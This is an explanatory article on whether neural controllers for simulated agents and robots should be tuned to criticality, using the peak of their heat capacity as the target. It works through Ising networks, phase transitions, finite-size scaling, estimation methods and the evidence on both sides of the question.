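# Criticality and maximal heat capacity as design targets for adaptive neural controllers

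## Order, disorder and the boundary between them

A neural controller is a network of simple units that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. The readings set the states of some units, the units influence one another, and a few of them drive the agent's wheels or legs. Depending on the strength of its connections, the same network can fall into a fixed pattern and hardly react to anything, or its activity can be close to noise. The edge-of-chaos hypothesis holds that networks compute, adapt and evolve best near the boundary between these two behaviours. Some researchers therefore train or evolve controllers to operate at the boundary, which they locate by the peak of the network's heat capacity, a measure from statistical physics of how strongly its energy fluctuates.

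The hypothesis dates from the late 1980s and came from work on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by the same local rule. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Langton (1990) varied the share of entries in the rule table that lead to anything other than a resting state. At low shares all activity stopped within a few steps, and at high shares the cells soon produced noise. In between, a row of 128 cells took longer to settle as the share rose, from about 60 steps at 0.40 to almost 1,000 at 0.45. Langton reasoned that computation needs such long-lived and far-reaching patterns, and proposed that it arises most readily near such a transition. Norman Packard had already evolved cellular automata to perform a task, and concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the boundary. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) disputed this in *Revisiting the Edge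 of Chaos* after running a similar experiment. According to *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (2012), the biologist Stuart Kauffman similarly postulated that evolved gene networks would process information best near the edge of chaos.

### A network with an energy

The controllers that researchers tune by heat capacity are Ising networks, which computer scientists also call Boltzmann machines. The model began as a description of magnets. Each unit i has a state sᵢ, either +1 or −1. A bias hᵢ pulls the unit toward one of the two states. A coupling Jᵢⱼ makes units i and j tend to agree if it is positive and to differ if it is negative. Every complete pattern of states has an energy,

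E = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where the second sum counts each pair once. The better a pattern satisfies the biases and couplings, the lower its energy.

A network with one sensor unit, one hidden unit and one motor unit is about the smallest that could steer anything. In this example, the hidden unit couples to each of the other two with strength 1, and there are no biases. There are eight possible patterns. If all three units agree, the pattern satisfies both couplings and E = −2. If the sensor unit or the motor unit alone differs from the other two, the pattern satisfies one coupling and violates the other, so E = 0. If the hidden unit differs from both its neighbours, the pattern violates both couplings and E = +2.

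The Boltzmann distribution gives a pattern with energy E the probability P = exp(−βE)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all patterns and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly energy affects probability. At β = 0 all eight patterns are equally likely. The distributions for three other values of β are as follows.

| Patterns | Number | Energy | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
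|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 2 | −2 | 30% | 78% | 99.5% |
| Sensor or motor unit alone differs | 4 | 0 | 50% | 21% | 0.5% |
| Hidden unit differs from both | 2 | +2 | 20% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |

The temperature here has no physical meaning. The inverse temperature β only multiplies the network's biases and couplings, so doubling β is the same as doubling all of them.

A simulation reaches this distribution without computing Z by updating one unit at a time. *Exploring Criticality as a Generic Adaptive Mechanism* (Aguilera and Bedia, 2018) uses a form of the Glauber rule that sums the input to a unit, Hᵢ = hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, and sets the unit to +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2βHᵢ)). If the sensor and motor units are at +1 and the hidden unit is at −1, the hidden unit's input is 2. It then has a 98% probability of being +1 after its next update at β = 1, and a 60% probability at β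 = 0.1. Moves that raise the energy are possible at any finite β but become rarer as β grows.

If the couplings are the same in both directions and the rule applies to every unit, each pattern eventually appears as often as the Boltzmann distribution predicts. A working agent meets neither condition. *Learning Criticality in an Embodied Boltzmann Machine* (Aguilera and Bedia, 2017) points out that the environment fixes the sensor units, which act on the rest of the network but receive no direct input from it, and that this can distort the distribution. The foraging agents in *When to be critical?* (Khajehabdollahi, Prosi and colleagues, 2023) also have asymmetric couplings, so the paper treats its computed heat capacity as an approximation.

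### What a phase transition is

The three-unit table already shows the competition between energy and number behind a phase transition. Each of the two patterns in which all units agree is more likely because its energy is lower, but the other patterns are more numerous. In a large network, disordered patterns vastly outnumber ordered ones, and which group is more likely overall can change at a definite value of β.

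The standard example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid in which each unit has a coupling of 1 to each of its four neighbours and no bias. If the +1 units are black and the −1 units white, the grid at β = 0.2 looks like television static with some small clumps, and the average state is zero. At β = 0.6 nearly the whole grid has one colour, determined by chance, with scattered, short-lived exceptions. The critical point between these two regimes is β = ln(1 + √2)/2, about 0.44. Physicists call the transition continuous because the average state grows from zero without a jump, unlike the density of water when it boils. The growth is still steep, and on an infinite grid the average reaches 0.75 at β = 0.45 and 0.91 at β = 0.5.

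At the critical point, the grid has patches of every size, with smaller patches of the other colour inside them. Units far apart become correlated, a tiny outside push has a very large effect, and disturbances take a very long time to die out. In *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, Muñoz (2018) lists diverging correlations and responses among the features common to many kinds of critical points. These properties are attractive for a controller, which has to respond to weak signals and keep some trace of earlier ones.

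All of this is exact only for an infinitely large system. In a finite network, every average is a ratio of finite sums of exponentials in β, which changes smoothly and cannot have a kink or become infinite. A finite grid in the ordered phase will also eventually wander from mostly black to mostly white, so its long-run average is zero. Quantities that would diverge in an infinite system only peak in a finite one, and Muñoz describes using such peaks as a stand-in for true criticality. On a grid of 8 × 8 units, Aguilera and Bedia found that two versions of the heat capacity peaked around the infinite grid's critical value. Many of the controllers are smaller still. Most of those that Khajehabdollahi and colleagues evolved have twelve units, and calling a network of that size "critical" can only mean that it is near a peak.

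### Three different boundaries

The literature on neural criticality draws mainly on three of the many ways a system can pass continuously from one kind of collective behaviour to another, and authors often conflate them. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems* (Erdi and Ribeiro, 2026), an editorial that calls the criticality hypothesis "continuously debated", describes networks that must stay at the edge of chaos and avoid runaway activity, although chaos and runaway activity lie beyond different boundaries. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (Stephenson and Macomber, 2026) goes further and treats the correlation length of a magnet and the largest eigenvalue of a recurrent network's weight matrix as functionally equivalent measures.

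The critical temperature separates order from disorder in an Ising network. Subcritical here means ordered, with the temperature below critical and β therefore too high. The units of an ordered network need not all agree. When couplings of both signs are present, as in most controllers, the network stays in the low-energy patterns its weights favour, and its response to a given input is nearly deterministic. In a supercritical network, random flips overwhelm the effect of the weights.

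In networks where activity spreads, the boundary separates activity that dies out from activity that sustains itself. Muñoz illustrates it with the contact process, a model also used for epidemics. Each active unit falls silent at rate 1 and activates silent neighbours at rate λ. If every unit is a neighbour of every other, the active fraction ρ follows dρ/dt = (λ − 1)ρ − λρ². For λ below 1, the only steady state is silence, and the network is subcritical. For λ above 1, the active fraction settles at 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 1, a single active unit can set off cascades of widely varying size, which neuroscientists call avalanches, and the probability of a cascade of size S falls off as S^(−3/2).

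The third boundary is the "edge of chaos" in the proper sense. If two copies of a deterministic recurrent network start in almost the same state, the Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which they move apart. Small differences die out when the exponent is negative, in which case the network is subcritical, and grow when it is positive, in which case the network is chaotic. The boundary is simple to calculate for Kauffman's Boolean networks, in which each on-or-off node follows a random rule with K other nodes as inputs. If each entry in the rule tables is "on" with probability p, flipping one node changes an average of 2p(1 − p)K nodes at the next step. The boundary lies where this number equals 1, which is at K = 2 for evenly balanced rules (p = 0.5) and at p of about 0.21 or 0.79 for K = 3.

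An Ising network at low β and a chaotic network both look irregular, but the Ising network's irregularity comes from randomness in its update rule, while a chaotic network can be irregular without any randomness. Stronger connections also affect the two networks differently, so "subcritical" can mean that the weights are too strong in one study and too weak in another.

| Boundary | Subcritical | Supercritical | Usual effect of scaling up all weights |
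|---|---|---|---|
| Order to disorder (Ising) | Ordered, nearly deterministic | Nearly random | Toward subcritical |
| Dying to self-sustaining activity (branching) | Activity dies out | Activity sustains itself | Toward supercritical |
| Stable to chaotic dynamics (recurrent) | Small differences shrink | Small differences grow | Toward supercritical |

A network can be close to one of these boundaries and far from another. In *Is cortical criticality unique?*, Kanders and Stoop (2016) simulated 128 spiking neurons and strengthened all the connections until the network passed the avalanche critical point, where avalanche sizes follow a power law. If the edge of chaos had been at the same point, the largest Lyapunov exponent would have changed sign there. It stayed positive, at 17.8 per second below and at the critical point and 16.4 above it. The chaos came from a single neuron that fired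 spontaneously and was chaotic even in isolation, so this is a rather special counterexample. *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks* (Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues, 2017) followed up with ensembles of networks and again found an avalanche critical point with no edge of chaos at the same place. Kanders and Stoop also note that the few studies in which the two coincided used simplified units with no dynamics of their own. Ising units are similarly simple, so the spiking results do not show how far apart the boundaries lie in an Ising controller.

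Recordings from a macaque suggest a similar separation. In *Two types of criticality in the brain*, Dahmen, Grün and colleagues (2017) analysed 155 neurons in the animal's motor cortex during a reaching task. The neurons' summed activity fluctuated weakly and briefly, whereas avalanches would produce large, long-lasting fluctuations. Correlations between pairs of neurons averaged near zero but varied widely, and in the paper's model such a spread arises only when many combinations of neurons are close to instability. The conclusion depends on that model because nobody can measure the tissue's stability directly. Dahmen and colleagues add that the two kinds of criticality can coexist, even within one local network.

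### From a property of networks to a design target

A controller works in a loop. In the simulations of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, an agent moves over a flat surface looking for food. Four sensor units receive the direction and distance of the nearest food particle and the agent's speed and energy reserve. The program then makes ten passes of Glauber updates through four hidden and four motor units, and reads the motor units. Two of them control forward acceleration. If both are at +1 the agent speeds up, if both are at −1 it slows down, and if they differ it does neither. The other two control turning. The agent moves, and the next round begins with new sensor values. The robots in *On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots* (Braccini, Roli and colleagues, 2022) use the same loop, but with a Boolean network of 1,000 nodes that is updated once per round.

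A change to the controller, such as a higher β, makes the agent move differently and so changes the controller's input. Testing the network on recorded sensor values leaves out this effect, so the boundary found this way may not be where the behaviour of the whole agent changes.

Making criticality a design target means choosing a controller's parameters for their distance from the boundary between order and disorder, not only for success at a task. Aguilera and Bedia leave the task out of training. In *Criticality as It Could Be* (2017) they train a controller to reproduce correlations taken from an Ising grid at its critical point, and in their 2018 work they adjust the weights to raise an approximate heat capacity directly. The hope is that a controller at its most sensitive will develop useful behaviour without being trained for it. In *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies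 of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots*, researchers apply the target to the robot's body instead. They evolve bodies toward a target distribution of avalanches, then train controllers for walking, jumping and escaping from a narrow space.

Weaker versions use criticality only as a starting point. Braccini and colleagues draw their networks from ordered, critical or chaotic ensembles and then let the robots adapt to a task. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues start populations on either side of the Ising boundary or close to it, and selection for foraging can then move them away from where they started. A result in favour of critical starting points therefore does not show that the finished controller should be critical.

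The choice of measure also determines which of the three boundaries the designer targets. An avalanche score tests for the boundary of self-sustaining activity, and a Lyapunov exponent tests for the boundary of chaos. A heat-capacity peak relates to the boundary between order and disorder, and tuning a controller to it does not determine where the controller lies relative to the other two.

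## How heat capacity is computed and what a peak shows

The heat capacity of a body is how much its energy rises when its temperature rises by one unit. An Ising network has a mean energy ⟨E⟩ and a temperature T = 1/β, so the same definition applies to it: C = d⟨E⟩/dT. Simulations can more easily use two equivalent formulas, based on how much the energy fluctuates or how fast the entropy changes.

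Both start from Z, the sum of exp(−βE) over all patterns. Differentiating ln Z with respect to β gives minus the mean energy, and differentiating again gives the variance, so d⟨E⟩/dβ = −Var(E). A small rise in T lowers β by β² times as much, and therefore

C = β² Var(E).

The entropy S = −Σ P ln P measures how widely the probability is spread over the patterns. If M patterns were equally likely and the rest impossible, S would be ln M, so exp(S) is an effective number of patterns. For the Boltzmann distribution S = β⟨E⟩ + ln Z. On differentiation the terms in ⟨E⟩ cancel, which leaves dS/dβ = −β Var(E), or

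C = −β dS/dβ.

If C = 5, for example, raising β by 1% lowers the entropy by about 0.05 and the effective number of patterns by about 5%.

In the three-unit controller described earlier, with energies of −2, 0 and +2, the formula reduces to C = 2β²/cosh²β. At β = 0.1 the energy has a large variance, 1.98, but the factor β² reduces C to 0.02. At β = 3 the network almost never leaves its two lowest-energy patterns, and C is 0.18. Between these values, C peaks at 0.88 when β = 1.2. In any finite network whose patterns do not all have the same energy, C is zero at both extremes of β and positive in between. Every such network therefore has a peak, so finding one is not evidence of a critical point.

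### What the network is sensitive to

A network at its heat-capacity peak is often called maximally sensitive, and this is exactly true for proportional changes in β. The Fisher information measures how much information one observation provides about a parameter. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the observed pattern changes with that parameter. For β this rate is ⟨E⟩ − E, so the Fisher information about β is Var(E). The Fisher information about ln β is β² Var(E), which equals the heat capacity C.

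Physicists who design thermometers use the same result. In *Quantum thermometry with k-local Hamiltonians*, López González, Mehboudi and colleagues (2026) write the Fisher information about T as C/T². An unbiased estimate of temperature from ν independent readings therefore has a typical relative error of at least 1/√(νC). For 100 independent patterns from a network with C = 5, the relative error in β is at least about 4.5%.

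The problem for a controller is that changing β affects it differently from sensory input. *Adaptation to criticality through organizational invariance in embodied agents* (Aguilera and Bedia, 2017) describes varying β as exploring the parameter space along one specific direction. A sensor reading instead pushes particular units toward +1 or −1.

The three-unit controller shows that the two kinds of sensitivity can differ greatly. The average state of the motor unit is tanh²β when the sensor unit is at +1 and −tanh²β when it is at −1. At β = 0.1, tanh²β is 0.01, so the motor unit hardly responds to the sensor. The value rises to 0.69 at the heat-capacity peak and 0.99 at β = 3. This controller therefore transmits its input best deep in the ordered regime, where its heat capacity is small.

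More generally, if an input changes the bias of unit j, the average state of motor unit m changes at the rate β Cov(sⱼ, sₘ). This response depends on the covariance between two units, whereas heat capacity depends on the variance of the energy. In a large magnet both are largest at the critical point, which is why one might hope to use heat capacity as a stand-in for the response to inputs. In a network of twelve units, however, they can peak at quite different values of β.

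### A peak without any interaction

The simplest warning example has no couplings at all. Suppose that N units each have the same bias h. Each unit has energy −h or +h regardless of what the others do, and

C/N = (βh)²/cosh²(βh).

This specific heat peaks at 0.44 when βh is 1.2, where each unit is in its preferred state 92% of the time. Twelve such units have a total heat capacity of 5.3 at the peak. The peak comes from separate units that are each partway between random and fixed, without any collective behaviour. Foraging controllers like those of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues have no bias terms, but a fixed sensor value acts on a hidden unit exactly as a bias would, so part of their heat capacity can come from the same effect.

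Coupled units can also have a heat capacity peak without a phase transition. An open chain of N units, each coupled to the next with strength 1, has C = (N − 1)β²/cosh²β. The three-unit controller is the case N = 3. The heat capacity peaks at β = 1.2 whatever the chain's length, but the chain has no phase transition at any temperature above zero.

Independent units can be identified by a specific heat that does not change with N. *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons* (Tkačik, Mora and colleagues, 2014) uses this as a control for a model fitted to recordings from a salamander retina. Independent neurons with the same spike rates have a heat capacity exactly proportional to their number, while the fitted model's heat capacity grows faster.

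### The largest possible peak

A network of twelve units has 4,096 possible patterns. Suppose it spends half its time in one favoured pattern and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 4,095. At β = 1, the favoured pattern's energy must then be lower than that of the others by ln 4,095, or 8.32. The energy takes only two values, each half of the time, so its variance is a quarter of the squared gap. This gives C = 17.3, more than three times the maximum for twelve independent units.

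Hardly any other arrangement has a higher heat capacity C. Because −ln P equals βE plus a constant, C is also the variance of −ln P. *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference* (Reeb and Wolf, 2013) derives the maximum of that variance for any number of patterns d, which lies just below ¼ ln²(d − 1) + 1. The variance reaches this maximum only when one pattern is favoured and all the others are equally likely. For 4,096 patterns, the maximum is about 18.3, and the favoured pattern has 61% of the probability. *Individual quantum probes for optimal thermometry* (2014) finds the same optimum for thermometers, with one state at the lowest energy level and all the others at a single excited level.

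Such a network switches between a frozen state and noise. Physicists call this phase coexistence, as with ice and water at 0 °C. The transition is discontinuous, unlike the continuous one described in the edge-of-chaos literature. A learning rule that only maximizes heat capacity could therefore bring the network to the wrong kind of transition.

A twelve-unit Ising controller has at most 78 biases and pairwise weights, so it cannot set the energies of its 4,096 states independently. *Optimal Thermometers with Spin Networks* (Abiuso, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) used gradient-based optimisation to look for the pairwise networks with the highest heat capacity. For seven or more units, the search found a star-shaped network, in which one hub unit couples equally to all the others. The other units have no couplings among themselves, and each has a bias as strong as its coupling to the hub. When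 the hub is in one state, the bias and coupling cancel, so the other units are free to take any pattern. When the hub flips, the two add up and hold the other units in place.

In a star of twelve units, the hub switches the other eleven between a single pattern and 2,048 equally likely ones. Abiuso and colleagues proved that the star's best heat capacity lies between the theoretical maxima for N − 1 and N units. For twelve units these are 15.5 and 18.3, and the actual value is close to the lower one. One solution at β = 1 is a rather special design, with weights of about 2.2 and a hub bias of about 20. But the heat capacity still appeared to grow with the square of N when the search kept all weights within fixed limits. López González and colleagues emphasise that pairwise networks of realistic size stay well below the theoretical maximum, and that terms linking three units at once close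 much of the gap.

### Why growth with size matters

Every finite network has a heat capacity peak, so evidence for a transition has to come from how the peak changes as the network grows, an analysis called finite-size scaling. The change in height alone distinguishes several cases.

| Network | Specific heat at the peak as N grows |
|---|---|
| Independent units or a chain | Constant, or levels off at 0.44 |
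| Mean-field magnet | Levels off |
| Fully connected spin glass | Levels off |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | Grows as ln N, by about 0.17 per doubling |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | Grows roughly as N^0.058, by 4% per doubling |
| Phase coexistence | Grows in proportion to N |

The last row follows from the switching argument. If a network spends a fraction p of its time in one phase and 1 − p in the other, switching alone contributes p(1 − p)(ΔE)² to the variance, where ΔE is the energy difference between the phases. Because ΔE is proportional to N, the variance grows as N² and the specific heat as N. The steepest growth in the table therefore indicates coexistence rather than a continuous critical point.

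Heat capacity can stay finite at a real critical point. In a mean-field magnet, where every unit couples equally to every other, the specific heat of an infinite network jumps from 0 to 1.5 at the critical point and never exceeds 1.5. The response to a small uniform bias does diverge there, so the most important sign of criticality does not appear in the heat capacity.

An untrained controller with random weights of both signs resembles a spin glass much more than a square grid. Spin glasses are Ising networks with random positive and negative couplings that no pattern can satisfy all at once. In the standard fully connected version, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the specific heat of an infinite network is 0.5 at the transition and falls off on both sides. In three-dimensional spin glasses, the specific heat has a broad, rounded maximum at a temperature somewhat above the transition.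 The controller's heat-capacity peak therefore need not grow without limit even if there is a transition, and it need not lie exactly at the transition.

At a transition, the peak should also narrow and settle at a fixed value of β as N grows, so its height alone is not a sufficient test. Each doubling of N shrinks the width by a factor of about 1.4 on the two-dimensional grid and by a factor of 2 at coexistence, but does not change it for independent units. A histogram of the energies is a useful further check, because two separate humps suggest coexistence.

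### Four ways to estimate it

For small networks, a program can list every pattern and compute C exactly. A twelve-unit controller with its four sensor units held fixed has eight free units and 256 patterns. The energies do not depend on β, so the program can use the same list to compute the whole curve. Each additional free unit doubles the length of the list. With 24 free units, as in the larger controllers of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, the list has about 17 million entries, and with 100 it is too long to enumerate.

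Monte Carlo sampling replaces the list with a long run of random updates. The program records the energy during the run, then multiplies its variance by β² to get the heat capacity. Tkačik and colleagues ran two million sweeps at each temperature, a sweep being roughly one attempted flip per unit. The run can get stuck, however. In the idealised twelve-unit network with C = 17.3, a Glauber update leaves the favoured pattern with a probability of 1 in 4,096, so an average stay lasts 4,096 updates, or about 340 passes through the network. If a run stayed in either phase throughout, its energy would not vary and the computed heat capacity would be zero.

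Annealing reduces this risk. The program starts the network at a much higher temperature, where it moves freely, and gradually cools it to the temperature of interest. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues do this because strongly ordered networks can take a very long time to escape a poor local optimum, which distorts the estimate. Annealing helps a run find low-energy patterns but does not guarantee that the run visits two phases in the right proportion.

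Another kind of sampling estimates n(E), the number of patterns with energy near E, from which the heat capacity C can be calculated at every temperature. Tkačik and colleagues used one such method, Wang–Landau sampling, alongside ordinary Monte Carlo, and the two estimates of the entropy agreed to within one percent. n(E) also gives another way to understand the peak in heat capacity. Mora and Bialek (2010) explain in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* that C depends on the curvature of ln n(E). In a large system, C is larger when the curve is flatter at the typical energy. Where the curve is almost straight, patterns become more numerous about as fast as they become less probable as E rises, so the energy can vary over a wide range.

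All of this requires an energy function that describes the network's behaviour. A controller coupled to a body and an environment may not have one, so Aguilera and Bedia used the entropy formula instead. Their controllers drove a simulated car out of a valley or swung up a double pendulum. The researchers ran each agent for a million steps at each of 101 values of β between 0.1 and 10, and counted how often each pattern of the hidden units occurred. They computed the entropy S from these frequencies, fitted a smooth curve (a cubic B-spline) through the 101 values, and used its slope to calculate the heat capacity, C = −β dS/dβ.

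This method does not need the energy, but it has other limitations. The number of patterns limited the calculation to 16 hidden units, which have 65,536 patterns. For networks with up to 64 hidden units, Aguilera and Bedia computed the entropy of only the four sensor units. The height of the peak also depends on the smoothing, because the method takes the slope of a noisy curve, although they report similar results with other settings. More fundamentally, the two formulas for C are equal only for a Boltzmann distribution with fixed energies. In a working agent, a higher β also changes the sensor input, so the slope measures how the entropy of the whole loop responds to stronger weights. A peak may therefore reflect a change in the car's movement as much as a transition inside the network.

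The remaining method defines a temperature for data that has none. For any probability distribution over patterns, Mora and Bialek define a pattern's energy as −ln P, where P is its probability. They then raise every probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives a distribution for each value of T. T = 1 gives the original distribution, a higher T evens out the probabilities, and a lower T concentrates them on the most likely patterns. The heat capacity at T = 1 is the variance of −ln P, and some researchers take a peak in heat capacity near T = 1 as a sign that the system is close to critical.

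Experimenters can't adjust this temperature in living tissue, and changing it in a model of neurons alters both the firing rates and the correlations. Tkačik and colleagues therefore also tried a second family of models, in which they scaled the interactions by a factor α and readjusted the biases to keep every neuron's firing rate the same. In their retinal model, the specific heat peaked near the original network whether they varied the temperature or α. The same check would also help with a controller, because a peak that appears only when the biases grow along with the interactions could come from the biases.

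### The distance to criticality

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues measure each agent's distance to criticality by multiplying its β by a factor c, computing the heat capacity for many values of c, and finding the value that maximizes it. The distance is δ = log₁₀ c for that value. A network with δ = −0.3 reaches its peak if all its weights are halved, so it is subcritical, or too ordered. A network with δ = +0.3 reaches it if they are doubled. New networks with random weights between −1 and 1 peak near β = 1, so an initial β of 10 corresponds to a δ of about −1, and an initial β of 0.1 to about +1.

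δ can be computed for any network, even one with no phase transition. For example, twelve independent units with βh = 12 would have δ = −1. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether δ measures the distance to a critical point or only to a point of strong energy fluctuations.

An evolved controller cannot be used to test whether the peak grows with network size, because there is no larger version of the same network to compare it with. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues instead used random networks of 12, 25 and 100 units. A third of the units were sensors and a third were motors, with no direct connections between the two groups. To make the sizes comparable, they divided the weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. The specific heat peaked around β = 1.5 and the peak was higher in larger networks. They infer from this that a critical point exists.

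The stable location is good evidence that δ means roughly the same thing at different sizes. The rising height is weaker evidence, because three sizes are too few to tell whether the peak grows without limit or levels off. The comparison with spin glasses makes levelling off a serious possibility, and in the mean-field magnet, too, the peak rises with size at first. The test also used random networks, so its results may not hold for evolved controllers, whose weights are shaped by selection.

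To check how the sensors affected the result, the researchers took the fittest agent from each of 54 independent runs of 4,000 generations and computed the average heat-capacity curve in three ways. In the first, the sensor units were free to flip like all the others. In the other two, the researchers held them at values recorded from agents in either the first or the last generation. The peak moved only slightly, but the agents looked more subcritical with free sensors than with the inputs they actually received, so the researchers used the last generation's recordings to define δ.

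When the inputs are recorded sensor readings, the network's mean energy differs from one reading to another. If a program pools the energies from many readings and takes a single variance, the result includes these differences as well as the network's own fluctuations. Computing the variance separately for each reading and then averaging the variances excludes the differences in mean energy.

With asymmetric connections, even a careful calculation gives only a proxy, and it can miss a change. Suppose unit A pushes unit B to agree with it, while B pushes A equally hard to disagree. The two contributions to the energy cancel, so every pattern has energy zero and the computed heat capacity is zero at every β. Yet the pair cycles through its four patterns in a nearly fixed order at high β and flips at random at low β. The entropy formula also misses this change, because all four patterns remain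 equally frequent.

The heat capacity C describes a network that has settled into its equilibrium distribution for a given input, but the environment keeps changing the input. The foraging agents' networks make ten passes between sensor readings, which may be too few to reach equilibrium near a critical point or deep in the ordered regime. In a test of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 passes, agents became fittest with 20, but the researchers chose 10 to save computing time. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how fast its network settles, which C does not measure.

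### Measures that follow activity over time

Heat capacity depends only on how often each pattern occurs, not on the order in which they occur. The usual measures for the other two boundaries depend on that order.

To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher runs two copies of a network from almost identical states, with the same input, and averages the logarithm of the factor by which the difference between them grows at each step. Two copies of an Ising controller must also use the same random numbers, or they would separate by chance alone.

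The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, is quicker to compute because it requires no simulation. In a network that updates as x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t)), a small disturbance of the silent state x = 0 dies out if the spectral radius is below 1. For large random N × N matrices whose entries have variance g²/N, the radius is close to g. However, the spectral radius does not account for the input. Strong input pushes the units into the flat parts of the tanh curve, where they respond less, so a network with a spectral radius above 1 can still have a negative Lyapunov exponent.

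For spreading activity, the corresponding number is the branching ratio m, the average number of units that one active unit activates at the next step. The boundary is at m = 1. Below it, the effect of a disturbance fades over about −1/ln m steps, which is 9 or 10 steps for m = 0.9 and about 50 for m = 0.98.

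## Theoretical reasons for and against operating near a critical point

Proponents of criticality claim that a system near a critical point performs better, because it responds to weak signals, keeps a trace of earlier ones and has many possible responses. They also claim that it evolves better, because mutations change its behaviour by useful amounts. Roli, Villani and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamical criticality*, separate these claims and note that both can be true. The claims need different tests, because a network could be easiest to improve near a critical point but work best elsewhere.

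### Responding to weak and strong inputs

In *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality*, Kinouchi and Copelli (2006) studied a network of simplified neurons. Each unit is at rest, active or recovering. An outside stimulus activates resting units at rate r, and an active unit can also activate its neighbours. The network's response F is the fraction of active units, averaged over about 1,000 time steps.

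The dynamic range measures how widely stimuli can vary in strength before the network stops distinguishing them. Kinouchi and Copelli compare the stimulus that raises F by 10% of its possible increase with the one that raises it by 90%, and express the ratio in decibels. In simulations of 100,000 units, the dynamic range peaked at a branching ratio m of 1, the boundary of self-sustaining activity. Their approximate equation for F fits the simulations well, and solving it for units with ten neighbours and five states gives these values:

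| Branching ratio m | Strongest stimulus ÷ weakest | Dynamic range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no coupling) | 47 | 17 dB |
| 0.8 | 150 | 22 dB |
| 1 | 430 | 26 dB |
| 1.2 | 155 | 22 dB |
| 2 | 60 | 18 dB |

Below m = 1, coupling amplifies weak inputs by letting each stimulus set off a short cascade, but F remains proportional to r. At m = 1, when activity is low, neighbours activate units as fast as active units fall silent. Only crowding then balances the input, as some activity reaches units that are already active or recovering. Crowding grows as F², so F grows as √r, and a stimulus 10,000 times weaker produces a response only 100 times weaker. Above m = 1, the network is active even without a stimulus, and this activity hides weak inputs.

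The result is robust within this kind of model, although Larremore and Shew (2010) point out in *Predicting criticality and dynamic range in complex networks* that m = 1 no longer marks the critical point when some units have far more connections than others. Such a response can also arise without a collective critical point. Muñoz describes hair cells in the inner ear, which operate close to the point where they begin to oscillate on their own. At that point, a single cell's response grows as the cube root of the input.

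The main difficulty for a controller is that F pools activity across the whole network over a long time. A foraging agent has to know the direction of food as well as the strength of a signal, and it may read only a few motor units after a few updates. Even if the total activity is highly sensitive, the right motor unit may not respond.

### Memory, delay and noise

Disturbances also fade slowly in networks at or near a critical point. In the contact process described earlier, a small disturbance fades over about 1/(1 − λ) time units when λ is below 1, which is 10 units at λ = 0.9 and 100 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1, activity decays only as 1/t. Muñoz suggests that living systems could use this slow decay as memory on many timescales.

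The response to a weak, steady input also grows as 1/(1 − λ), because the effects of earlier input persist and add to those of the latest input. A controller therefore cannot have this kind of sensitivity without the delay.

Noise accumulates in the same way. The simplest example is a single variable that follows x(t+1) = m·x(t) + input + noise, where the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1.

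| m | Response to a steady input of 1 | Standard deviation of x | Steady signal ÷ noise | One-step signal ÷ noise | Steps to complete 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 22 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.20 | 114 |

As m approaches 1, a steady signal becomes easier to detect because the noise partly averages out, but a signal that lasts one step becomes harder to detect because x retains more noise from earlier steps. Whether slow relaxation helps therefore depends on how long the important signals last and how soon the agent has to act on them.

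In an Ising controller, randomness also affects the motor units directly, which is why the three-unit controller transmits its input less reliably at its heat-capacity peak than deep in the ordered regime. Muñoz lists a large repertoire of activity patterns as a possible advantage of criticality, but a repertoire is useful for control only if the input determines which pattern appears. If the same input produces a different pattern each time, the output is unreliable, although the variation may help an agent explore.

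The benefits of operating near a critical point do not necessarily peak at the same place. Roli and colleagues describe Lizier's work on random Boolean networks, in which information storage increased toward the edge of chaos and fell beyond it, while information transfer peaked slightly inside the chaotic regime. Critical networks balanced the two well but did not maximize both.

### Landscapes that selection can climb

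A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible design and places designs that differ by one mutation next to each other. Selection can climb a smooth landscape in small steps, but on a rugged one it soon gets stuck on a minor peak. *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"* (Kauffman, 1991) relates this ruggedness to the dynamics of Boolean networks.

In a chaotic network, any small change in wiring or logic drastically alters its behaviour, so useful changes cannot accumulate. Deep in the ordered regime, mutations have so little effect that the network adapts too slowly when its environment changes abruptly. Near the boundary between order and chaos, the fitness landscape is smooth in some directions and rugged in others. Kauffman expects the most evolvable systems to lie in the ordered regime close to this boundary, rather than exactly on it.

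The argument assumes that the network's dynamics largely determine the shape of the fitness landscape, but the task can matter more. *Evolution of a population of random Boolean networks* (2008) describes selection for networks whose dynamics withstand a change in the state of one node. The landscape had a huge plateau of maximum fitness that spanned the entire space of networks, so a population could change greatly without crossing a valley. Roli and colleagues also compare two sets of evolutionary experiments. Networks became critical on all three tasks in one set, but not on every task in the other. They suspect that the choice of fitness function explains the difference.

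Some of the evidence for operating near a critical point is close to circular. In a simulation that Roli and colleagues review, selection favoured networks that kept their existing attractors (the states or cycles into which they settle) and also produced new ones, and the population moved to the edge of chaos. But this fitness function rewards the same combination of stability and novelty that critical networks are supposed to offer.

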